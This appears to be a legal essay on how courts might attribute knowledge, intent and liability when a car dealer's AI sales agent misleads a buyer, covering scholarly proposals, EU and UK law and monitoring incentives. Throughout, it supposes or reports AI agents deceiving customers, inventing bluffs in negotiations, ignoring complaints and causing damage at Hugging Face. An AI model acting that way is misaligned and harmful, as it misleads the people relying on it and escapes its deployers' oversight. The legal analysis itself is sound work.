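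Narrow questions don't always help. Mance discusses a Canadian case in which the buyer of a building at least suspected that the seller was making a mistake. The buyer checked with a superior that the junior employee handling the sale had authority, but did not ask about the deal itself, though doing so might have exposed the error. A dealer who asks the vendor whether the agent follows advertising rules, but avoids asking what it does with fault reports, behaves similarly.

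But with delegation, the avoidance often comes before the suspicion. An owner who stops reading the inbox on the day she installs the agent is probably just saving time, which is why people buy such agents. If the vendor's weekly summary leaves out fault reports by default, she has not even chosen to stop seeing them. When she later suspects something, the system already keeps the information from her, and she only has to leave it that way. That may not be enough under the US Supreme Court's test, which requires deliberate action.

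It is also unclear how specific her suspicion has to be. Say she sells 400 cars a year through the agent and believes that 2% have a serious fault that someone has reported by email. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least one of the 400 cars has such a fault is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%, while the chance for any particular car is 2%. She is almost certain that her agent will mislead somebody, but she has no strong reason to think that it misled the customer who bought the hatchback. A customer suing for fraud has to prove what the dealer knew about the car that customer bought, so the 99.9% figure may not help. It could be much more useful to a regulator challenging the dealer's sales practices as a whole.

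An AI agent may also avoid information without anyone asking it to. A sales agent on a tight computing budget might stop opening emails from garages, much as the vending-machine agents came to dismiss most refund requests. The owner herself would not have avoided anything. To count the agent's avoidance as hers, a court would need the same kind of attribution rule it would need to count the agent's knowledge as hers.

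## Counting what the system aims at as the deployer's intent

Suppose the court treats the dealer as knowing what was in the garage's email because the agent had opened it. To prove fraud, the customer who bought the hatchback generally must also show that the dealer meant her to rely on the false statement. If a salesman had read the email and then called the car sound, a jury would readily infer that intent. But the agent may have overlooked the sentence about the brakes in a long input.

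A log can show what an agent retrieved, but it can't prove that the agent wanted anything. The owner's purpose doesn't supply the missing intent either, because she wanted to sell cars and had never thought about this customer.

Tort law narrows the gap a little by treating people as intending a result if they know it is substantially certain to follow. The owner may be almost certain that her agent will mislead somebody over the course of a year, but this kind of statistical certainty probably isn't enough. A company that builds a long bridge is also almost certain that some worker will get hurt, and few people would say that it intends the injury.

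### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) accept that current AI programs do not have intentions as people do. They worry that rules based on intent may therefore give immunity to anyone who uses one. They would adapt two methods that courts already use when they cannot tell what a person or company was thinking.

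- A court could ascribe an intention, by presuming that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.
- A court could ignore intentions and apply a standard of conduct. Where a person would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, those who design, maintain and deploy an AI program would have to act reasonably.

The law often makes liability depend on what people actually thought, in order to protect their freedom. A journalist who could lose a lawsuit over any honest mistake about a politician would write less about politicians. US law therefore requires public figures who sue for defamation to prove that the writer knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason does not apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. Their argument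 is convincing for the program but less so for its deployer. A small dealer who could be sued over every error her agent makes may switch it off, even if her customers like being able to get answers at midnight. Ayres and Balkin think a negligence standard is flexible enough to avoid discouraging useful technology.

The two methods lead to different results for the hatchback. If the court ascribes an intention, it asks whether it was foreseeable that the customer would believe the agent and buy the car. It was, so the dealer could be liable for deceit. Under the standard of conduct, the dealer is liable only if the dealer was careless, for example by not testing how the agent handled reports of faults.

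Most of Ayres and Balkin's examples rely on standards of conduct, though they do not say which method suits which wrong. If a language model invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, for example, they would treat the model like a badly designed product and ask whether its designers took reasonable care over training data, filters and testing.

They also say that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not reduce anyone's duty of care. But their standard of conduct can make the duty stricter. A salesman's careless mistake about the brakes is not fraud, but a dealer who carelessly deployed an agent could be liable for a wrong that normally requires intent or recklessness. It would be harsh to make her pay the punitive damages a swindler might owe.

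### Five signs of an intentional act

Gervais and Nay argue that courts have never needed direct evidence of what someone was thinking to find intent. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct would have convinced a reasonable person that he was serious. Gervais and Nay therefore treat intent as a tool for assigning responsibility, and ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of a particular rule. The same conduct could count as intentional in tort law but not in criminal law.

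They propose five factors, which would apply to the hatchback roughly as follows.

- **Autonomy.** The owner told the agent to answer questions and sell cars, and the agent composed the false answer itself.
- **Persistence.** It would count against the dealer if the customer had hesitated and the agent had tried one argument after another to close the sale.
- **Reliance.** The dealer presented the agent as a source of reliable information about her cars.
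- **Opacity.** Nobody can reconstruct why the agent left out the garage's warning.
- **Context.** Gervais and Nay would find intent more readily in areas such as finance, health care and services for children. Used cars are not on their list, but bad brakes can kill.

Opacity doesn't fit well on this list, because an unexplained statement is not more likely to be deliberate. It is a better reason to put the burden of explaining the system on the dealer, who controls it. Gervais and Nay similarly suggest that courts could draw conclusions against defendants who can't explain their own systems. They don't assign weights to the factors, so two judges could agree on every fact about the hatchback and still disagree about intent.

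The dealer would probably be liable in tort for the agent's misrepresentation, much as she would be for a salesman's. Gervais and Nay would not attribute criminal intent to the agent, so the dealer's guilt would depend on her own state of mind.

### Fifty trials with no change of goal

Juries infer purpose from persistence, as when a burglar tries the door, then the window, then the skylight. Gervais and Nay tested whether an AI agent persists similarly. They told it to build a small web server with a login system, then disrupted its work with missing software components, file permission errors, conflicts with other programs and a corrupted configuration.

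In fifty trials, the agent never switched to a different goal. It rarely just repeated a failed command, and when it gave up, it acknowledged the obstacles. It succeeded most often when all four kinds of failure occurred together, apparently because it then abandoned the failing tools and tried something new, such as another programming language.

In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. One was supposed to keep the cost down and obtain the source code, while the other was supposed to maximise revenue and protect the seller's intellectual property. Every negotiation ended in an agreement. The agents invented budget limits and cost constraints, although nobody had told them to bluff.

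The coding result is weaker evidence of intent than it looks. An agent that changed its goal in 6% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of showing no change in fifty trials. More basically, the agent persisted with a lawful goal that someone had given it. A satnav also recalculates the route after every wrong turn without changing the destination. The burglar's persistence incriminates him because burglary is a crime, but the dealer's agent persists in selling cars, which is lawful. Whether it committed fraud depends on how it sold them, and the coding task did not test whether its agent would use wrongful means.

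The negotiations are more relevant, because a made-up budget limit is a false statement that can win a better price. But Gervais and Nay do not report how often the agents did this, and human buyers also bluff about budgets without anyone calling it fraud. Li and colleagues' findings about false claims in the vending-machine emails also call for caution, because a falsehood can help an agent reach its goal without being deliberate.

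Claude Code, an AI coding agent, designed and ran both experiments and did the preliminary evaluation, with little human steering. Gervais and Nay present this as further evidence of autonomy, but it also makes the results less reliable, because they partly depend on one AI system's assessment of another.

The experiments may be better evidence about deployers than about agents, because a dealer who has read about the experiments cannot easily claim that an agent's false answer was unforeseeable.

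### Tracing the agent's aims back to people

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) use three features of an AI system as evidence about the people who built and deployed it. They do not try to decide whether the system has intentions of its own. The examples in the table are invented.

| Feature | What it is evidence of | Example from the dealership |
|---|---|---|
| The goals that people gave the system | Intent | The prompt says, "Sell 30 cars a month. Don't volunteer problems." |
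| The harm that the system could predict | Foresight | The agent's log contains the warning "service email may contradict this answer" |
| The system's safeguards | Care | Nobody set the agent to forward fault reports to a mechanic |

They then draw a graph with points for people, companies and AI agents, and arrows showing how they influenced one another. A judge or jury gives every arrow a weight, such as heavy, moderate or light, based on the three kinds of evidence. An AI agent can't be liable, so the graph traces its conduct back to people and companies.

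In the main example, a user asks a program called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and it creates further bots that copy protected material. The arrow from the developer is heavy because the developer had prioritized fast data collection over legal checks, its own tests had revealed the copying, and its only safeguard was a list of known pirate sites. The arrow from a user who innocently asked for a report is light, but it would be heavy if the user had told CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions.

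For the hatchback, the dealer's arrow might be moderate if she gave the agent an ordinary sales target and never tested it, which would suggest negligence. The instruction not to volunteer problems would make the arrow heavy and could support a finding of recklessness. The developer would share the liability if it sold the agent after its own tests had shown that the agent ignored service emails.

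The graph helps sort evidence, but its weights are judgements, as Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge. A judge who already thinks the dealer behaved badly will probably give the dealer's arrow a heavy weight. The method also does less to establish intent than its first feature suggests. Three of the five real cases Mukherjee and Chang apply it to, including the one against Workday, involve claims that do not require intent. They also accept that a broad goal such as "maximize user engagement at all costs" may be evidence only of recklessness or negligence. An instruction to sell cars would be even weaker evidence of intent.

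Mukherjee and Chang would expect more of a developer whose system is better at predicting harm, and would treat the developer as knowing about any risk the system flagged. But if courts treated deployers the same way, a dealer who wanted deniability would prefer an agent that logs no warnings. A court could count this choice as a missing safeguard, but the customer would have to show that a reasonable dealer would have chosen differently.

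### Treating the agent as an employee

In 2015 an assembly robot at a car-parts plant moved into an area it should not have entered and killed a worker, Wanda Holbrook. Her husband sued five robotics companies. Diamantis (2021) points out in *Algorithms Acting Badly* that he could not simply argue that one of them had killed her, and had to look for an earlier careless act that led to her death. The law traditionally assumes that companies act through people, so it is hard to say what a company did when a machine caused the harm.

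*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) calls an algorithm "employed" if a company has substantial control over it and gains substantial benefits from it. The algorithm's conduct would then count as the company's own, and the company would be liable for harm the algorithm causes as if it were a human employee. Control and benefit are also the reasons for holding companies responsible for their employees.

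This settles who acted, but fraud also requires a state of mind. Diamantis (2019) proposes treating a company that uses algorithms in employees' roles as having the same mental states as a company whose employees behave the same way. A court would identify those mental states by looking for patterns of harmful conduct.

Suppose garages reported faults in 24 of the dealer's cars last year, and the agent told the buyers about only two. If human salesmen had done this, a jury would hardly believe they had forgotten the other 22, so it could find that the dealership had deceived its customers on purpose. The company would then be liable for fraud, though the theory would not by itself make the owner or the developer personally liable. If the hatchback were the only known case, the evidence of intent would be much weaker.

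The comparison with salesmen has a weakness. Jurors infer that salesmen lied because jurors know that people read their emails and want their commission, but the agent's 22 omissions might all come from one faulty filter. Diamantis's main reply would be that equal treatment removes the incentive to automate to escape liability, whatever happens inside the software. That is persuasive if the dealership left the filter in place for a year, because the omissions are then also evidence about the people who failed to fix it, but less so if all 22 sales took place in one weekend.

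It may also be hard to decide who employs the agent. The vendor can change the model overnight and earns a monthly fee, so it also has some control and some benefit. Diamantis's *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023) says that most available models of vicarious liability for algorithms fail his criteria. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* calls his approach "an elegant repair" but argues for a new offence instead.

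### A careful dealer and an act nobody foresaw

Attributing intent to a deployer seems unfair if she took every reasonable precaution. Suppose the dealer tested the agent on 500 questions about faulty cars, and it mentioned the fault every time. She also had a mechanic check the garages' emails. But the garage's report on the hatchback was a photograph of a handwritten note that went only to the agent, which misread it.

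The proposals would probably treat this dealer and a careless one as follows.

| Proposal | Careful dealer | Dealer who never tested the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ayres and Balkin, ascribed intent | May be liable for deceit if the harm was foreseeable | Liable for deceit |
| Ayres and Balkin, standard of conduct | Not liable | Liable for failing to take reasonable care |
| Gervais and Nay | May be liable in tort, but not guilty of a crime | Liable in tort, and perhaps guilty of a crime if she knew of the risk |
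| Mukherjee and Chang | Not at fault if neither reasonable checks nor the agent's own warnings revealed the risk | Liable for negligence, perhaps with the developer |
| Diamantis | Liable only if a company would be liable for the same conduct by a salesman | The same, but a pattern of false answers would make intent easier to infer |

One reply to the objection is that a dealer can be liable for a salesman's lie to a customer even if the dealer trained and supervised him well. But the agent didn't lie to anyone; it misread a note. If a human employee had made that mistake, there would be no fraud to attribute to anyone, so treating the agent like an employee should protect the careful dealer. Ascribing intent based on foreseeable consequences could remove that protection.

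Another reply is to give the dealer a defence if she proves she took care. Ayres and Balkin mention a US Senate bill from December 2023 that would have removed the requirement to prove intent in certain securities cases involving AI, unless the defendant had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing it. Such a defence would reward testing, but the customer would still have a car with bad brakes and might have to rely on another claim, such as breach of a promise.

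Compensation and punishment should probably have different rules here. There is a good case for making the dealer refund the $9,000 even if she was careful, because she chose to sell through an agent and kept the money, but calling her a fraudster requires more than that.

### Executives and scapegoats

If a court attributes intent to the company, the people who run it may go unpunished. Suppose a large dealership's sales director demands higher sales and tells his staff not to bother him with details. The dealership's AI agent misleads 200 buyers, and the company pays a fine. The shareholders bear the cost, while the director keeps his bonus. Prosecutors who have already won against the company have less reason to investigate him. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* suggests that AI may eventually lead to a system in which companies are accountable and managers' personal fault plays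 only a marginal role.

Attribution to the company does not bar a case against the director, though. Mukherjee and Chang put individuals and companies at separate points on their graph, so the director would have his own arrow. They also cite the innocent-agent doctrine, under which someone who willfully causes a blameless intermediary to commit a crime is as guilty as if they had committed it themselves. The doctrine would cover a director who told the agent to hide faults. Glad of the Justice Department takes a similar view of executives who send AI agents to fix prices.

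But the doctrine requires the director to have willfully caused the crime, and this director only asked for sales. The objection is therefore strongest against executives who benefit most from deniability. Attributed intent should at least not replace an investigation of what the director knew and chose.

Another worry is that talk of an agent's intent will make the agent a scapegoat, letting a deployer say that its agent went rogue instead of admitting that it never tested the agent. Diamantis opposes making algorithms legal persons partly because they have no bodies to jail and no money to pay with, and Mukherjee and Chang warn that an AI "person" could shield its developer and deployer. *Forms of Robot Liability* argues that punishing robots is neither coherent nor feasible at present, but that corporate responsibility could extend to robots that a company controls and that operate for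 its benefit.

Gervais and Nay reply that attributing an agent's conduct to someone else does not make the agent a person. After TikTok's algorithm recommended a video of the dangerous "Blackout Challenge" to a user, the Third Circuit treated the recommendation as TikTok's own conduct. The algorithm helped explain what TikTok had done, but it did not become a defendant.

This answer works well in a civil case because the agent's conduct counts as the dealer's, so she gains nothing by blaming the agent. It is weaker in a criminal case if accepting that the agent "decided" to lie makes jurors less inclined to blame the owner. A prosecutor might do better to talk about the owner's choices and leave out the agent's intentions.

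### Recklessness on the day of deployment

Gervais and Nay recommend roughly this for criminal law. They would ask what the owner knew when she switched the agent on, and whether she consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. She may be guilty even if she did not foresee the particular false statement. Under this approach, the careful dealer is safe, the sales director cannot escape blame by attributing the intent to the company, and nobody has to decide what the agent was aiming at.

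Timing is still a difficulty, because the owner deployed the agent months before it said anything about the hatchback. But suppose she had signed a stack of certificates reading "this car is in sound condition" and let a machine hand one to every buyer. She would have been reckless about the truth of each certificate, even though she had never seen the cars. Letting an agent vouch for the cars is not very different, as long as she realised that nobody was checking its answers.

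Whether the risk was unjustifiable depends on the alternatives. Suppose salesmen failed to mention 30 of every 100 reported faults, and tests show that the agent omits 20. The risk is substantial, but the owner has reduced it, so it would be strange to convict her for deploying the agent. If the agent omits 60, and a mechanic could check the emails for $40 a month, the case against her is much stronger. It is stronger still if she leaves the agent running unchanged after the first complaints.

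Recklessness at deployment can't replace intent for offences that require purpose unless a legislature changes them or creates new ones. It also doesn't cover an owner who never thought about the risk. Gervais and Nay expect owners' claims that they never considered it to become less believable as evidence about agents accumulates. But published tests prove only that a risk exists, and a prosecutor still has to show that the particular owner knew of it.

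They add that a deployer who deliberately declines to test an opaque system may be willfully blind. This goes too far if it covers everyone who fails to test a system, because an owner who has never heard of such tests has not deliberately avoided anything. Willful blindness fits better if another dealer has warned her that the agent hides faults, the vendor offers her a free report on how it handles them, and she asks the vendor not to send it.

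## Rules under which ignorance does not help

A dealer who asks her vendor not to send a report on how the sales agent handles faults can benefit from not knowing only if her liability depends on what she knew. Some rules make her liable whatever she knew, and others make her liable for failing to find out.

### Paying for the agent's mistakes

Strict liability requires no proof that the defendant knew of a danger or was careless. In the United States it mainly covers defective products. If a factory fitted a car with a cracked brake disc, the manufacturer would be liable to a driver injured as a result, however thorough its inspections were. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that courts usually judge services by whether the provider took reasonable care, and that software has features of both products and services.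 They think AI agents become more like services as they gain autonomy, so negligence combined with vicarious liability may suit them better than strict product liability.

Vicarious liability would make the dealer pay for the agent's careless answer about the brakes even if she had chosen, tested and supervised the agent well. The customer would have to show that the answer would have been a tort if a salesman had given it, and that the agent was doing the dealer's work. The dealer might reply that the agent was more like an independent contractor, for whose wrongs a client usually isn't liable. Courts look at the contract and at how much control the client had, and a dealer who writes the agent's instructions and can switch it off at any time has a lot of control. Even if a court extends the doctrine to software, a customer who alleges fraud must still prove a dishonest state of mind, so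 the doctrine works better for claims of carelessness.

### When not looking is the breach

A principal can also be liable for her own carelessness. Gabison and Xian describe two such claims, negligent selection and negligent supervision of an agent. If the dealer bought the agent without checking how it handled faults, or never reviewed its answers, the customer can sue her for that. Her saying that she never looked would tend to support the customer's claim. But the customer has to show what a reasonable dealer would have checked, and that the check would have prevented the harm.

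A draft legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, takes a similar approach for England. It starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality, so liability must rest with people and companies, according to Bird & Bird's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce publishes consultation on its Legal Statement*. CMS's *UKJT consultation* adds that professionals must take reasonable care in choosing, supervising and verifying AI. An accountant who uses an AI system without investigating it first has probably breached that duty, and telling the client about the system does not excuse her. (She may also breach her duty by failing to use AI at all.)

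American banks have had a criminal version of this duty for years. Congress made it a federal crime to willfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, and TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 in a case about such failures. The failure to maintain the programme must be willful, but a bank can't defend itself by saying that it didn't know which customers were criminals, since the programme is meant to identify them.

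Executives can face a similar duty personally. The Supreme Court has twice upheld a senior officer's conviction for violations that employees had committed, first in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and again three decades later in *United States v. Park* (1975). An officer can be convicted without taking part in the violation or knowing about it, but has a defence if he or she was powerless to prevent it. This rule covers the sales director who demands results and no details, but courts apply it only under a few statutes, such as those on food and drugs.

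### What the EU requires of deployers

The EU's AI Act requires deployers to monitor the performance of systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. They must also follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. A deployer that has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend use and tell the developer and the authorities. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An employer that set its hiring software's logs to expire after seven days would violate the act even if the software treated every applicant fairly. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

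These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves that date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Neither rent-setting software nor a car dealer's sales agent is on the high-risk list.

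The AI Act does not give victims a right to compensation. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make their lawsuits easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and sometimes presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Victims would still have had to establish the fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and withdrew it later that year.

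The new Product Liability Directive goes further in not requiring fault. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. If a company refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

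But this liability falls mainly on the manufacturer, which for an AI agent means the developer. A deployer becomes liable only if it substantially modifies the product. The directive also does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help a tenant who paid too much rent or a customer who overpaid for a car.

### Failing to prevent a fraud

Under the UK's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, a large organisation is guilty of failure to prevent fraud if a person associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients, even if its managers did not know about the fraud. The offence has applied since 1 September 2025, according to the government's page *Offence of failure to prevent fraud introduced by ECCTA*.

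Suppose a salesman at a large English car dealership reads in the garage's email that a car's brakes are faulty, but tells the customer they are fine because he wants his commission. The Home Office guidance *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024) explains that a court can infer that he also intended to benefit the company, because he earns commission only if it makes the sale. To convict the company, the prosecution must prove his fraud beyond reasonable doubt, even if nobody charges him, but it does not have to prove that any director knew.

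The dealership then has a defence if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures for preventing fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. It might show that it trained its sales staff, sent fault reports to a mechanic and checked a sample of sales. If it fails, the penalty is a fine.

An organisation is large if it meets two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. A dealer who sells 400 cars a year at about $9,000 each has a turnover of about $3.6 million, so her business is almost certainly too small to count as large.

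### Whether an AI agent can be an "associated person"

An AI agent could give the same answer. Under the act, associated persons include employees, agents, subsidiaries and anyone else who performs services for or on behalf of the organisation. Courts must consider all the circumstances, not just the formal relationship, and the AI agent does perform services for the dealership in the ordinary sense.

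An AI agent is still almost certainly not an associated person. The broad test is whether a *person* performs services, and under English law software is not a person. Even if a court treated the agent as a person, it would also have to find that the agent committed fraud, which for a false statement means acting dishonestly and knowing that the statement is or might be untrue.

The vendor is a more likely candidate because a company is a legal person. A vendor that runs the dealership's sales desk may perform services on its behalf, but one that only supplies software provides a service *to* the dealership, which the Home Office says is not enough. Even a vendor that runs the sales desk would have to commit fraud, so the prosecution would normally need to show that someone at the vendor was dishonest.

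The offence of failing to prevent fraud is easiest to apply when an employee approves what the AI writes. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical finance director who approves an AI-drafted announcement that a project has become a profitable contract. He knows the contract is unsigned and assumes he can blame the AI if anyone asks. The law firm thinks the origin of the error would be largely irrelevant. Investigators would ask what he knew, what he had learned about the AI's limitations, and whether he had prompted it for good news. Training him about AI errors could help prove his guilt, because he need only know that a statement *might* be misleading, but it would also help the company show that it had reasonable procedures.

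The case is much harder if nobody approves the announcement. The Law Commission reviews the law of England and Wales, and its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) considers companies that let AI write to investors without a human checking each statement. The paper concludes that criminal liability would be difficult to establish, according to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*. So a company that wants deniability has a reason to remove the finance director from the process, although a manager who removes him while expecting false statements may be committing fraud herself.

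### An offence that needs no guilty person

Darryl Slabe, writing in Tech Policy Press in August 2026, proposed an offence that would avoid this problem. The prosecution would have to prove that the defendant developed and deployed an AI system, and that the system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute. Internal use would count as deployment. The defendant could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe was responding to the OpenAI agent incident at Hugging Face, which he thinks no existing offence squarely fits. Hugging Face did not sue, and worked with OpenAI to repair the damage.

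Slabe prefers a new offence to Diamantis's proposal, which would count an algorithm's conduct as the company's own. That proposal would make the company guilty of whatever the AI did, however good its precautions were. The pattern of harm that Diamantis relies on to show intent may also be hard to prove. Under the new offence, prosecutors would only have to prove the harm and its connection to the company's system, so they would not have to fit an AI's behaviour into a crime written for people.

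The last reason is the strongest, because people gain nothing by avoiding knowledge that is not an element of the offence. But as worded, the offence would cover few of the principals who might want deniability, because a landlord or car dealership normally deploys a system that somebody else developed. The threshold could also be a problem. A pricing program that costs each of 10,000 tenants $30 a month does $3.6 million of harm a year, but that total would count towards the threshold only if the statute allows prosecutors to add up small losses.

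### When it pays a company to look

Making a company liable regardless of what it knew does not necessarily make it want to know. Arlen (1994) named this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, and Arlen and Kraakman (1997) illustrate it with an example in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*. If a company does not monitor its employees, they commit five wrongs a year and the authorities detect one in five, an average of one a year. If it does, they commit only three, but monitoring also produces evidence, so the authorities detect half, an average of 1.5 a year.

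Let *n*₀ and *n*₁ be the number of wrongs without and with monitoring, *p*₀ and *p*₁ the chances of detecting each one, *F* the fine and *M* the cost of monitoring. Under strict liability, the company expects to pay *n*₀*p*₀*F* if it does not monitor and *n*₁*p*₁*F* + *M* if it does. It will monitor only if

*M* < (*n*₀*p*₀ − *n*₁*p*₁) × *F*

In the example, *n*₀*p*₀ is 1 and *n*₁*p*₁ is 1.5, so the right-hand side is negative. The company will not monitor even if monitoring is free, and a higher fine only strengthens its incentive not to monitor.

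If liability requires knowledge, the chance of proving that the company knew also matters. Call it *k*₀ without monitoring and *k*₁ with it. The condition becomes

*M* < (*n*₀*p*₀*k*₀ − *n*₁*p*₁*k*₁) × *F*

Monitoring usually makes *k*₁ much higher than *k*₀, which makes the condition harder to meet.

Suppose the wrongs are an AI sales agent's deceptions, and a large dealership can reduce them from five to three by reviewing its logs and correcting it. Each deception does $20,000 of harm, the fine is $100,000 and monitoring costs $15,000 a year. The chance of proving knowledge is 10% without monitoring and 80% with it. (These figures are invented, apart from the numbers of wrongs and the detection rates.)

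| Rule | Expected cost without monitoring | Expected cost with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Liability requires knowledge | $10,000 | $135,000 |
| Strict liability | $100,000 | $165,000 |
| Fine falls to $40,000 if the company monitors and reports | $100,000 | $75,000 |
| No liability if the company monitors | $100,000 | $15,000 |

The dealership should monitor, because spending $15,000 prevents $40,000 of harm. It will do so only under the last two rules. With a reduced fine *f*, the condition is *M* < *n*₀*p*₀*F* − *n*₁*p*₁*f*, and here the right-hand side is $40,000. If monitoring removes all liability, the condition is just *M* < *n*₀*p*₀*F*, or $100,000. (If deceptions also bring in profit, monitoring is less attractive under every rule.)

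Strict liability can also encourage monitoring. If monitoring reduced the deceptions to two and raised the detection rate only to a third, the dealership's expected cost would fall to about $81,700, and it would monitor. With AI agents, strict liability could either encourage or discourage monitoring. One correction can fix every copy of an agent at once, but an agent improves only if someone acts on what they find in the logs, whereas employees may behave better merely because someone is watching.

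Arlen and Kraakman also distinguish monitoring from prevention that creates no evidence. Suppose a filter prevents two of the five deceptions by sending some questions about brakes to a mechanic, while the detection rate stays at one in five. Under strict liability, the filter saves the dealership an expected 2 × 0.2 × $100,000, or $40,000, which equals the harm it prevents. Strict liability therefore gives the dealership good reason to install the filter, though little reason to read the logs.

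### Lower fines for companies that look and report

Removing all liability from a company that monitors makes the agent look cheaper than it is. Suppose the agent saves the dealership $50,000 a year compared with salesmen who would deceive nobody. If the dealership pays only the $15,000 for monitoring, it will keep the agent, even though monitoring and the three remaining deceptions together cost $75,000. The reduced fine of $40,000 corrects this because it equals the harm from one deception divided by the 50% chance of detection, so the dealership's expected costs match the total cost to everyone.

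The company must also want to report what it finds. Once it has discovered a deception, reporting costs it $40,000, while staying silent costs it $100,000 if the authorities find out anyway. If the chance of that is 30%, silence costs $30,000 on average, so the company says nothing. The fine for concealment would have to exceed about $133,000 to make reporting less expensive than silence.

Parts of this approach already exist. The US Sentencing Guidelines have reduced fines for companies with compliance programmes since 1991, though Arlen and Kraakman thought the incentives were inadequate. Since September 2024, the Justice Department's policy for evaluating such programmes has also covered AI risks (Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar, *AI and Corporate Compliance*, 2026). In the UK, a company accused of failing to prevent fraud may be able to negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends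 the case if the company meets agreed conditions. According to Law360, firms that promptly report their own failings will avoid prosecution.

Another solution is to stop courts from using a company's own audits against it. By the end of 1996, at least 18 US states had some privilege of this kind for environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman object that these privileges also protect the guilty employees. For AI, the privilege could prevent customers from getting the logs of an agent that deceived them.

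*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) considers immunity for companies that accept outside audits and disclose how they work, as well as no-fault compensation, which would pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. Combining the two would remove much of companies' reason to stay ignorant while still compensating victims. But somebody would have to fund the compensation, and charging every deployer the same amount would give careless ones little reason to improve.

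### Who would bear the cost

Critics worry that strict liability would discourage useful systems. This worry is more serious when the benefits go to other people than when the deployer gets most of them. A deployer whose agent saves her $50,000 and does $20,000 of harm still has reason to use it, but a free clinic that earns nothing from an agent answering patients' questions at night might switch it off after one claim. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, identifies benefits that go to others as one of the few real challenges AI poses for tort law, and recommends targeted changes instead of a new system.

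A deployer with little money creates the opposite problem. Suppose a small dealer has $30,000 and faces the same odds and fines as the large dealership. Without monitoring, she has a 67% chance of losing everything because the authorities detect at least one of the five deceptions, so her expected loss is about $20,000. If she spends $15,000 on monitoring, she has an 88% chance of losing the rest, and her total expected loss rises to about $28,000. The reduced fine gives her no reason to monitor, because $40,000 is still more than she has. Arlen and Kraakman suggest that authorities could inspect such firms' monitoring before anything goes wrong. Compulsory insurance might also help, if insurers charged less to dealers who test their agents.

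Small deployers may also have to pay for faults they could neither find nor fix. Gabison and Xian note that users may not be able to assess an agent's defects or change how it works, which favours making the developer liable. But a developer cannot foresee every use of its agent. The law could let a customer sue the deployer, and let the deployer recover the money from the developer. This would not help the deployer much if the developer's standard contract limits its liability to a few months' fees.

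Criminal liability raises a different objection, because a conviction expresses blame. Hasnas (2010), in *The Discordance of New York Central Jazz*, argues that convicting companies for their employees' crimes conflicts with the basic ethics of criminal law. Slabe accepts a version of this objection, and points out that American courts have largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties, such as the $250 fine in *Park*. He thinks convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express.

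A reasonable-precautions defence largely meets that objection, but it requires the company to prove its own innocence. That seems acceptable when the company holds the logs, chose the agent and decided how closely to watch it. It is harder to justify when a vendor keeps the records and refuses to share them with the company.
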